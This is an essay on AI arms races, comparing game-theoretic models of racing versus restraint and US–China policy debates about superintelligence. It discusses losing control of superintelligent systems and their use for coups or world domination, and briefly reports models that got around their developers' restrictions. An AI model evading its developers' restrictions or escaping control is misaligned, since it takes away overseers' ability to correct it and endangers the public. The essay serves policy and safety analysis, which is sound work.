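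The same assumptions make losing control both worse and more likely. A system that can defeat every army can also defeat its owner's. If its abilities grow suddenly, its developers will have little time to find new methods of control when the ones they used on weaker systems stop working. Even a system that stayed under control would give enormous power to the few people in charge of it, who might use it to overthrow their own government and end the American democracy the project was meant to protect.

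This is a good answer to anyone who makes both assumptions, but it is weaker against someone who thinks AI will spread gradually and wants a lead for ordinary economic reasons. Katzke and Futerman agree that a country can pursue a general lead in technology without racing for superintelligence. A government could also accept the whole argument and still decide to gamble. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning about this from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Recalling the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", the three fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

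In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States takes this gamble, accepting a 10 per cent risk of losing control because a 20 per cent chance of a Chinese superintelligence seems worse. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view during the Second World War, when scientists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than risk ending mankind.

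Katzke and Futerman don't expect governments to think like Compton. They hope the chance of a Chinese project can be reduced. In the example, the United States should wait if that chance falls below 10 per cent, so it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that China will hold back. The dangers of war and a coup make building less attractive. If they raised the total risk of building to, say, 40 per cent, the United States would need to be only 60 per cent sure.

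Katzke and Futerman conclude that even inspections that are far from perfect could keep both sides from racing, but this depends on how bad it is to be left behind. They illustrate the trust dilemma with a game in which each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the side it leaves behind gets 0. In that game, being left behind is barely worse than racing together, so a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. In the example of the United States and China, being left behind is as bad as anything can be, so a state needs to be 90 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. Diplomacy might be enough in the first case, but the second would probably require inspections.

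### Doing what the rival does

In the 2026 essay "On restraining AI development for the sake of safety", Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, gives an example with more human preferences. A country thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first and a 60 per cent chance if its rival does. If neither rushes, the chance is 10 per cent, and neither country ends up running the world by itself.

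If the rival is going to rush, the country should rush too. Building the AI first lowers the risk of extinction from 60 to 50 per cent and leaves the country in charge if people survive. The country should rush even if it would be just as happy with the rival in charge.

If the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10 to 50 per cent, but a country that rushes and survives runs the world instead of sharing it. Suppose the country values extinction at 0 and a world it runs at 100. Rushing is then worth 50 on average, and holding back is worth 90 per cent of the value it places on a shared world. It should hold back if it values a shared world at more than about 56, so it would have to dislike sharing power very much to prefer rushing.

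If the rival reasons the same way, two outcomes are stable, one in which both countries rush and one in which both hold back. Which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other. Carlsmith warns that a country that assumes its rival will race can cause it to do so. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing for superintelligence at all. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they note that the United States has allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China, which would be odd during a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, an American rush to beat China could lead China to start racing.

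The example leaves out the harm from waiting, which Carlsmith acknowledges. People will die during any delay from diseases that a safe superintelligence might have cured. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that, for people alive today, a slowdown of more than a few years is generally not worth it. Carlsmith replies that the average person has about a 0.75 per cent chance of dying in a given year, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about one percentage point. Cutting the risk from 50 to 10 per cent over ten years would lower it by an average of four points a year. The later years would probably lower it by less than the early ones, though, so even a builder with no rivals would at some point have a selfish reason to go ahead.

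### When the rival won't stop

If a builder's rival is certain to race, the builder has a selfish reason to hold back only if it would rather lose than race. It might prefer to lose if holding back made everyone safer.

Carlsmith mentions that this could happen if the second system is dangerous too, whereas in the example only the first one matters. Suppose both countries finish, and each system may or may not kill everyone, independently of the other. Then people survive only if both systems are safe, and the chance of that is 50 per cent of 40 per cent, or 20 per cent. If the country stays out, the chance is 40 per cent, so it should stay out unless it thinks a world run by its rival would be less than half as good as the world that follows a race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar result. Holding back alone can make sense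 over a range of high risks if the loser's system can also cause a catastrophe, but only when catastrophe is certain if the winner's system is the only one that matters. Many people who want to race expect the first superintelligence to be able to stop all the others, and if they are right, this reason for restraint disappears.

The builder's safety work may also protect its rival. In one example, from a spreadsheet linked in Grace's 2022 essay, the rival puts everything into speed. A builder that switches entirely to safety gives up its 50 per cent chance of finishing first, but half of the benefit of its safety work passes to the rival. Although misaligned AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom in this example, the builder does best to work only on safety, because a fairly safe victory for the rival is better than an unsafe victory of its own. Grace admits that the model is crude.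 It also assumes that the rival will use the research, which a rival in a hurry might not do.

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of holding back alone. In the first, a builder that is ahead uses up its lead, stopping to work on safety until the others have nearly caught up. The builder gives up little this way, but it may not gain much time. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and sooner if AI speeds up the research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted the United States to race partly so that it would have a lead to use for safety work. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan relies on China not attacking in the meantime, and on Washington caring enough about safety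 to use the lead that way.

The other way is to drop out of the race by slowing down or stopping, even though rivals will overtake. A builder might do this because it thinks the danger is too great, or because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity even if someone else will. It might also want to ease the pressure on others, or to follow the rule it would like everyone in its position to follow. Some of these reasons are moral and wouldn't move a purely selfish builder. The builder can then put its effort into safety research that everyone can use, but the danger from the companies or countries still in the race will depend on their own work.

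The people who make the decisions also have different interests from the public. Grace writes in TIME that whether Meta beats Microsoft hardly matters to most of us, but it may matter a great deal to researchers and investors who stand to become rich or famous. They would share the danger with everyone else but keep much more of the reward, so they could see a race as a good bet even when it is a bad one for their country.

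Even a shared fear of the danger might not make countries hold back. Carlsmith thinks countries could agree to limit computing power and still race in secret to improve their algorithms, because that research is hard to detect. Each might want all of them to stop, but carry on because it couldn't tell whether the others had stopped.

Some builders aren't afraid. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that it is wrong to picture everyone in AI as wanting to slow down but feeling forced to race. Carlsmith makes the same point about the games. A player who doesn't believe in the danger will rush whatever others do, and won't want an agreement for everyone to slow down. Only the first half of Carlsmith's example applies to a frightened country facing such a rival. In that half, the risk is 60 per cent if the country waits and 50 per cent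 if it gets there first.

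## The view that safety is a concession to rivals

A country that fears superintelligence and faces a rival that doesn't can either race, hoping to be the one in control, or try to make everybody stop. Advocates of these two policies usually oppose each other, but they agree that a developer who slows down for safety gives an advantage to anyone who keeps going, and neither group expects good engineering to change that.

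### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a full case for racing in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his online book *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and improve very quickly, and he thinks their builders may have to slow down for six months during this period to make sure they can still control the systems. A country two months ahead of China couldn't slow down for that long without losing its lead, but a country two years ahead could. If so, a country needs to build a large lead now to have time for safety later.

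Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty fanciful because he thinks governments will worry about losing control only once they believe that superintelligence is close and enormously powerful. By then they will also believe that falling a few months behind could leave them behind for good, so they will be more tempted to cheat on a treaty.

Aschenbrenner's main worry is what arms controllers call breakout, a dash to build the forbidden weapon before anyone can respond. Arms control in the 1980s could survive some cheating because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of nuclear warheads. If one side had secretly built a hundred more, the other could still have destroyed it in reply. But if both had cut their arsenals to zero, the first to build a hundred would have had a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks an AI treaty would be similarly fragile, since a secret crash programme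 might need only months to gain such an advantage. He adds that some of the arms limits agreed after the First World War, when military technology was changing fast, made the world less stable.

He would therefore negotiate only once America was clearly winning. China would then have no better option than to accept American safety rules, in return for a share of the benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs. His model is nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb.

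This precedent is weaker than Aschenbrenner suggests. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after the Second World War, and during that time it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union refused and built its own bomb. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, five countries had tested nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner could reply that a lead in superintelligence would be far more decisive than America's nuclear lead in the 1940s, but then his plan depends on superintelligence being as powerful as he says.

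Hunter Ash, a commentator who claims to be about as far from an AI safety advocate as anyone could be, defended racing with a different argument in a 2026 post on X. Nuclear peace depends on countries being able to own weapons without using them, since each side knows the other can hit back. But if the safety advocates are right about superintelligence, building it and using it are the same act. A country that keeps its promise not to build it will have nothing to hit back with if it discovers that its rival has broken the same promise, and it will be too late to start its own programme. Ash concludes that holding back makes no sense unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 per cent.

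Grace's games show that the threshold is far lower for anyone who thinks extinction would be much worse than victory would be good, provided the rival is holding back too. But Ash worries about a rival that only pretends to hold back, and a lower threshold doesn't help with that. The country would need a way to find out what its rival was doing while there was still time to respond.

### Washington's answer to the developers

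On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that President Trump, responding the next day, accepted the need for some regulation but offered no specifics. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who he said were bringing up things that wouldn't happen. He also said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins".

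Trump also suggested that winning would help with the risks. This resembles Aschenbrenner's view, except that Aschenbrenner wants a lead so that America has room to slow down at the critical moment, and Trump gave no sign of wanting to slow down at all. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, adds that Trump's allies dismissed the developers' fears as overblown or self-serving, and that a divided Congress was unlikely to pass significant safety laws before a major incident.

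*Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media described the same proposal as an American strategy to contain China, while European governments said that halting AI was not an option. Washington and Beijing each thought the slowdown would help the other. Beijing had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei wrote in his own essay that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complaining of fearmongering and malicious competition.

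The American armed forces had adopted the racing argument months earlier. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the defence department, issued an AI strategy to its senior leaders and commanders. Under the heading "Speed Wins", the department tells them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Officials are to weigh risks as if the country were at war. The department wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law.

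The memo is about how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, not about building superintelligence, and it doesn't define imperfect alignment or estimate either risk. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by how fast new technology spreads rather than whether it works reliably. This is slightly unfair, because the memo also calls for measuring each system's effect on missions. But those measurements come from using the systems in the field, so troops may be the first to find the faults. Richard Danzig's warning about military accidents applies here.

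By the summer the administration had partly accepted that point. In May Trump dropped a planned executive order on AI after last-minute calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Less than two weeks later he signed another, which lets developers voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government review before release (Klare, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, 2026). A memorandum that followed on 6 June still demanded faster adoption but also required rigorous testing to protect American troops. Klare attributes the change partly to models that had got around their developers' restrictions and partly to Anthropic's Mythos, whose skill at finding software flaws alarmed officials.

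Some safety measures are not concessions. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping that September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said what kind of incident would count. By November the plan also included sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Rendall and colleagues give an example from the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authority. The United States lost nothing by this, because it also wanted to prevent unauthorized Soviet launches. The racers' premise is more plausible for measures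 that slow development, such as delaying a release or stopping a training run.

### The case for binding everyone

People who want rules that bind all AI builders accept that some are careful but doubt that this is enough. Rendall and colleagues argue that building a powerful AI is quicker and easier without worrying about safety, so the builders who care least may finish first. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards AI with general, human-like abilities, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

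Even if every builder meant well, one might still release a dangerous system, because careful builders can disagree about whether a system is safe, and one who is wrongly confident will go ahead. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten builders each have a dangerous system, and each has a 5 per cent chance of mistakenly judging its own to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them releases its system. Better engineering would lower each builder's chance of error, but adding more builders would raise the overall chance of a release.

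The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Stuart Russell also signed, and said it wasn't really a ban but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. An engineer would require the same of a bridge, but this rule would apply to every developer in the world, and the statement doesn't say who would enforce it.

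The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tried to answer that question a month later. MIRI thinks that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and that a mistake would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), whose lead author is Aaron Scher, proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a twentieth of what outside experts think OpenAI used for GPT-4. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would be legal but monitored.

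The treaty would enforce these limits mainly by controlling chips. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised processors, which only a few factories can make, so inspectors could follow them from the factory to the data centre. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about as many as fit in two ordinary AI servers, would have to keep them in a registered building open to inspection. Members could also act against a country that refused to stop, with force as the last resort. This is meant to solve Aschenbrenner's problem, which is that breakout is tempting if a cheat can finish before anyone notices. The temptation is much weaker if the other members can find the chips early and shut them down.

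Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to build superintelligence, so the treaty also prohibits research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect. This ban would be the hardest part to enforce because, as Carlsmith notes, countries could continue such research in secret. Rendall and colleagues expect that people will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. MIRI accepts that technical progress could weaken its treaty, and that governments don't yet have the political will to sign it.

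Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper relies more on threats than on promises. It aims to deter anyone from starting a superintelligence project with the threat Katzke and Futerman describe, that rivals will attack the project before it is finished. Rivals might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, launch open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. The paper calls this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

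This partly answers Ash. A country without superintelligence may be unable to retaliate once its rival has it, but it can still attack while the rival is building it. Each side therefore has a selfish reason to stay below the point that would provoke an attack, even if the other is also working on AI. To make the threat less likely to start a wider war, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments make clear in advance what they would do at each stage and put their data centres far from cities.

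Aschenbrenner foresees much the same temptation to attack data centres, but he counts it among the dangers of the race. The threat can keep the peace only if both sides understand where the line is, and it isn't obvious when ordinary AI research becomes a bid to rule the world. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless, and they say it is unclear whether cyberattacks alone would be enough. But they also note that America risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A threat that both governments only half believe could be the worst outcome, because one of them might test it.

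### How large the prize is

For a company the prize is mostly money. Investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Aschenbrenner had written in 2024 that valuations would reach $10 trillion on the way to human-level AI. These valuations depend on profits that the companies haven't made yet, so a developer that fell behind could lose a great deal of value quickly. But investors have also valued several competing developers very highly at the same time, which would be odd if they expected one to take the whole market.

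The prize for a country could be much larger. In 2014 Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to let its owner dominate the world. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that people who favour racing seldom use the term and that they promise different things. Aschenbrenner expects a decisive advantage, whereas Amodei wrote of "robust military superiority", combined with an offer to share AI's benefits with countries that support democracy. Amodei hoped that this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left America as the only superpower.

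Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence of the military advantage of a technological lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of a year or two would matter as much as the coalition's lead of decades. He also expects economic growth of tens of per cent a year. If one economy grew by 30 per cent a year while another of the same size grew by 3 per cent, the first would be about ten times as large after a decade.

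Subordination to a dictator who won the race might also be permanent. Past dictatorships depended on soldiers and police who could refuse an order or join a coup. Aschenbrenner fears that a ruler with superintelligence could replace them with machines that always obey, and use lie detectors to find anyone disloyal. This fear, more than the hope of profit or glory, makes a large risk of catastrophe seem tolerable to people who would normally be horrified by it.

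Unlike Iraq, China has hundreds of nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence could deal with those too. Better sensors might find submarines, swarms of tiny drones might disable missiles on the ground, and cheap interceptors might shoot down the rest. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives reasons to doubt this. A country can keep the computers that control its missiles off every network, out of reach of hackers. A drone attack would probably miss some of the missiles, and even a few dozen surviving warheads could destroy the attacker's cities. The political scientist James Fearon, who contributed to Kreps and colleagues' collection, also thinks that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures.

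These objections are strong against an early superintelligence, which would have to win before its rival reacted, but weaker against one that has had years to invent things nobody has thought of. Even then, an attacker would need to be almost certain of destroying every warhead, and it could hardly test a new kind of first strike before relying on it.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the winner might not be able to dominate the losers completely, and that espionage could make any lead short-lived. Aschenbrenner himself provides some of the best evidence about espionage. He says the key ideas behind an American model could be passed on in a one-hour call, and that in 2024 Chinese spies could have stolen them from American laboratories almost at will. He therefore wants much tighter security. But unless that security works, the rival will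 soon have whatever discoveries racing produces, and the lead that was supposed to allow time for safety will disappear.

Physical limits could also delay any military advantage from AI. Rendall and colleagues note that even a brilliant weapon design has to go through procurement and production before an army can use it. If that takes years, a rival has time to respond. A two-year lead in software might then be about as valuable as a two-year lead in any other important military technology. Such leads are useful, but they have rarely allowed one great power to disarm another.

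A smaller prize would weaken the case for racing most, because few people would accept a serious risk of extinction for an ordinary advantage. It would also weaken the case for deterrence, since countries have less reason to bomb a data centre if they don't expect its owner to rule them. MIRI's case for a treaty would be almost unaffected, because it depends on the danger of the technology, not on what the winner gains. If anything, a treaty would be easier to keep, because cheating would bring a smaller reward.

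### Whether China is in the race

In 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that China would start racing for superintelligence once its leaders understood what was at stake, and he wanted America to plan on that assumption. He argued that China could build power stations much faster than the United States and could steal whatever algorithms it lacked. Later that year a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a government programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to reach human-level AI first.

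Two years later, Rendall and colleagues still doubted that China had joined the race. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which would gain from lighter regulation at home. In August 2026 Zuckerberg called for measures that speed up American innovation and slow down geopolitical rivals. Rendall and colleagues compare such lobbying to earlier cases where groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

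A claim can be true even if the people making it have a motive to exaggerate. Alibaba has a roadmap to superintelligence, and Klare quotes Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, who believes that China is racing to match the hacking abilities of Mythos and may be closer than many in Washington hope. But a company's ambition isn't a national programme, and a government can want better cyberwarfare tools without trying to build a machine that would overpower every other state. The lack of public evidence also doesn't rule out a secret Chinese project.

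The argument that safety is a concession applies to a rival who won't stop, and it persuades people in Washington in large part because they see China as that rival. If China is mainly trying to put AI to use in its factories and offices, an American laboratory that delayed its most dangerous work for six months would give up less than Aschenbrenner fears. It might lose customers to other American laboratories, but Congress could prevent that by making them all wait, without a treaty with Beijing.

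## When danger to the builder outweighs the prize

The less a builder gives up by waiting, the less danger it should accept to avoid waiting. Take a made-up example, in which an aircraft maker could deliver a new airliner now or spend another year testing the wing. Let V be what the maker gains if the wing holds, L what it loses if the wing fails, and H what it keeps by waiting. If p is the probability of failure, delivering now is worth (1 − p)V − pL on average. The maker should wait if that is less than H, which is the case when

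p > (V − H)/(V + L)

Suppose V is 100 and L is 1,000. The value of H depends mostly on the maker's rivals.

| What the maker gives up by waiting | H | Wait if the risk of failure is above |
|---|---|---|
| A few early orders | 95 | 0.5% |
| The whole prize | 0 | 9% |
| The whole prize, plus existing business worth 100 | −100 | 18% |

The wing is equally dangerous in every row of the table. A builder that would lose little by waiting should refuse a 0.5 per cent risk, while one that could lose its existing business by waiting should accept a risk of up to 18 per cent. Competition makes a builder more willing to take risks, even when it alone is in danger.

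But above a certain limit, the maker should still hold back even if its rival delivers. That limit falls as the possible loss grows. If the loss from a crash were 100,000 instead of 1,000, the limit in the last row would drop from 18 per cent to 0.2 per cent. When the hazard is private, a large enough possible loss always gives the maker a selfish reason to stop.

This works because a rival's crash does not harm the maker. If it harmed the maker as much as its own crash would, waiting would no longer be safe, and a larger L would make both waiting and building worse. Superintelligence may be such a shared hazard, and researchers have built several models of races to develop it.

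### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes one of the earliest models of an AI race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

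A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own system works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's system works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount δ raises its chance of winning by δ/μ. Taking a win from a rival is worth s × e, where s is the chance that the system works and e is how much the team prefers its own success to a rival's. But the cut also makes the team's own victories more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by δ/n, since each team wins one race in n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that value exceeds 1.

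With μ = 2 and enmity e = 1, two teams take no risks. Five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Each of the five is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about how dangerous its own victory would be. If the five teams halved their enmity, the chance of disaster would fall to 20 per cent.

Later models differ on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at a wide range of mental work. They find that adding companies makes the race faster and less safe. Polborn (2025) had earlier analysed a race in which everyone dies if the competitors pass an unknown danger point, and found that extra competitors make that race less reckless. In that model,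 the most reckless player alone determines which levels of danger the players can settle on. Even Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams can help when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

Their most surprising result is that more information can make disaster more likely. With two bitter enemies and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities. It rises to 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, because a team that finds out it is weak will gamble. If each knows both teams' capabilities, it is 42 per cent, because teams that discover they are close together cut corners to get ahead.

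In this last case, the leading team can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. If its lead is 0.3 and e is 0.5, its safety level is 0.6. To draw level, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which would give it a 30 per cent chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 60 per cent chance of a success worth 0.5, which is just as good. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would overtake it. A larger lead therefore allows more safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped, but the gain is smaller the more the teams dislike each other.

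The second team in this example holds back for the same selfish reason as the builder in Grace's spreadsheet. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of how states deploy risky technologies, has a similar result. If the rivalry is moderate or the state that is behind isn't very capable, that state doesn't deploy the risky technology unless it catches up.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, which weakens the warning that information can increase the danger. In their model, if small leads decide the race, letting states see each other's capabilities is more dangerous than letting them see only their own. If luck matters more, openness reduces the danger on average, because many states find that they are far apart and relax. Emery-Xu,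 Park and Trager recall that Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one.

Armstrong and colleagues assign the same value, 0, to a disaster and to losing to a hated rival (e = 1), though most people would rank human extinction far below defeat. These results therefore don't show what happens when the danger outweighs the prize.

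### If the rival might stop

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* removes this restriction. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence. The winner gets W and the loser gets −W, unless the winner loses control of its system, which happens with probability p and gives both sides D, a large negative number. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, and if neither builds, both get 0.

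When the rival holds back, building is worth (1 − p)W − p|D|, where |D| is the size of D without its minus sign. The builder does better to hold back too if this is negative, which is the case when

p > W/(W + |D|)

This is the airliner formula with H set to 0. If the rival isn't building, only the builder's own system can cause a disaster, so a shared hazard works like a private one. Above the threshold, the race is a stag hunt. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. Hunter Ash's figure of 50 per cent is right only if losing control is exactly as bad as winning is good. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, so a greater fear of China wouldn't turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

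A reader objected that decision-makers may put W very high, because superintelligence could let someone who is growing old live almost indefinitely. The post's author replied that few people in government think this way, though the heads of AI companies might. If W is as large as |D| for them, their threshold goes back up to 50 per cent.

The outlook is much worse if the rival is certain to build. A builder who stays out gets −W if the rival keeps control and D if it doesn't, for an average of −(1 − p)W − p|D|. A builder who joins the race has an even chance of W or −W if the winner keeps control, which averages to zero, and gets D if the winner loses control, so joining is worth −p|D|. Joining is therefore better by (1 − p)W, which is positive whenever p is less than 1.

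The size of the disaster no longer affects the comparison. If W is 1, |D| is 9 and the risk is 90 per cent, joining is worth −8.1 and staying out is worth −8.2. Both are terrible, but the builder who stays out faces the same 90 per cent risk with no chance of winning.

A builder is rarely certain what its rival will do. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, then with the same payoffs the builder does better to hold back when q is greater than (1 − p)W/(p|D|). The table gives the result when losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good.

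| Risk of losing control | Hold back if the chance that the rival does so is above |
|---|---|
| 5% | No chance is high enough |
| 15% | 63% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 11% |

As in Katzke and Futerman's example, a builder needs less trust in its rival when building is more dangerous. But the builder still races if there is no chance that the rival will hold back.

### A danger that cancels out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two builders who are already racing to release AGI. Whoever releases first pays a cost I and, if the system works, wins a prize V, while the other gets nothing. If the system fails, which happens with probability p, each builder loses a positive amount D. Going first is better than coming second when V exceeds I/(1 − p). D does not appear in that formula because both builders would lose it either way, which Tan calls the cancellation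 effect.

Releasing is worthwhile only if V is greater than (I + pD)/(1 − p). A builder will release at a lower V than this, and Tan calls the range between the two values the suicide region. In that range, a builder expects to lose by releasing its system but releases it anyway because it expects to lose more by coming second. For example, if I is 1, p is 15 per cent and D is 20, a builder will release once the prize reaches 1.2, although releasing isn't worthwhile until the prize reaches 4.7. If D is 200, the second figure rises to 36 and the first stays at 1.2.

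Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that companies behave the same way when there are enough of them. Below a critical number of companies, they gain on average from reaching AGI. Above it, they expect to lose by reaching AGI but still race. In an account by the policy school UChicago Harris (2026), Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The critical number also matters for policy, because giving each company more resources lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are few companies but raises it when there are many.

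D cancels exactly only if the two systems are equally likely to fail. Tan considers a builder that thinks its own system is safer, with a 15 per cent chance of failure against 20 per cent for the rival's. If D is 20, going first reduces the builder's expected loss by 5 per cent of 20, or 1, which equals the cost of release. It would therefore release the system even if the prize were worth nothing. The worse it expects a disaster to be, the more eager it is to release. Tan reads public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as examples of this reasoning. By the same arithmetic, a builder that thinks its rival is more careful has a reason to stand aside, but few builders seem to think that.

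One of Tan's remedies is to make part of the shared hazard private again. If a builder had to pay a penalty when its system failed, and its rival didn't, the penalty wouldn't cancel out the way a shared loss does. Tan calculates that the penalty would have to be 2D for the builder to give proper weight to its rival's losses as well as its own. But if the failure caused human extinction, no builder could pay twice the loss, and no one would be alive to collect it. Tan therefore suggests that builders pay a deposit in advance and forfeit it if they release a system without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong.

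A certain penalty can be much smaller than an uncertain one and deter equally well. In the example above, a certain loss of 6 deters as much as a 15 per cent chance of losing 2D, or 40. Even so, builders who expected to dominate the world might think it worth losing their deposit.

Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. If the loser were sure to get half of it, nobody would gain by going first. In the example, a share of 43 per cent would be enough. Both remedies need someone with authority over the builders. A government has that authority over its own companies, but nobody has it over the United States and China.

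### Holding back alone

Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about a rival that won't stop. They compare a state that races, accepting a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, with one that pauses to make its system completely safe. The state that pauses is less likely to win, but still can. The next table uses the formulas in their appendix to show the outcomes for one of two equally capable states.

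| This state | Rival | Chance that this state wins safely | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 50.0% | 0% |
| Races | Pauses | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| Pauses | Races | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Races | Races | 42.5% | 15.0% |

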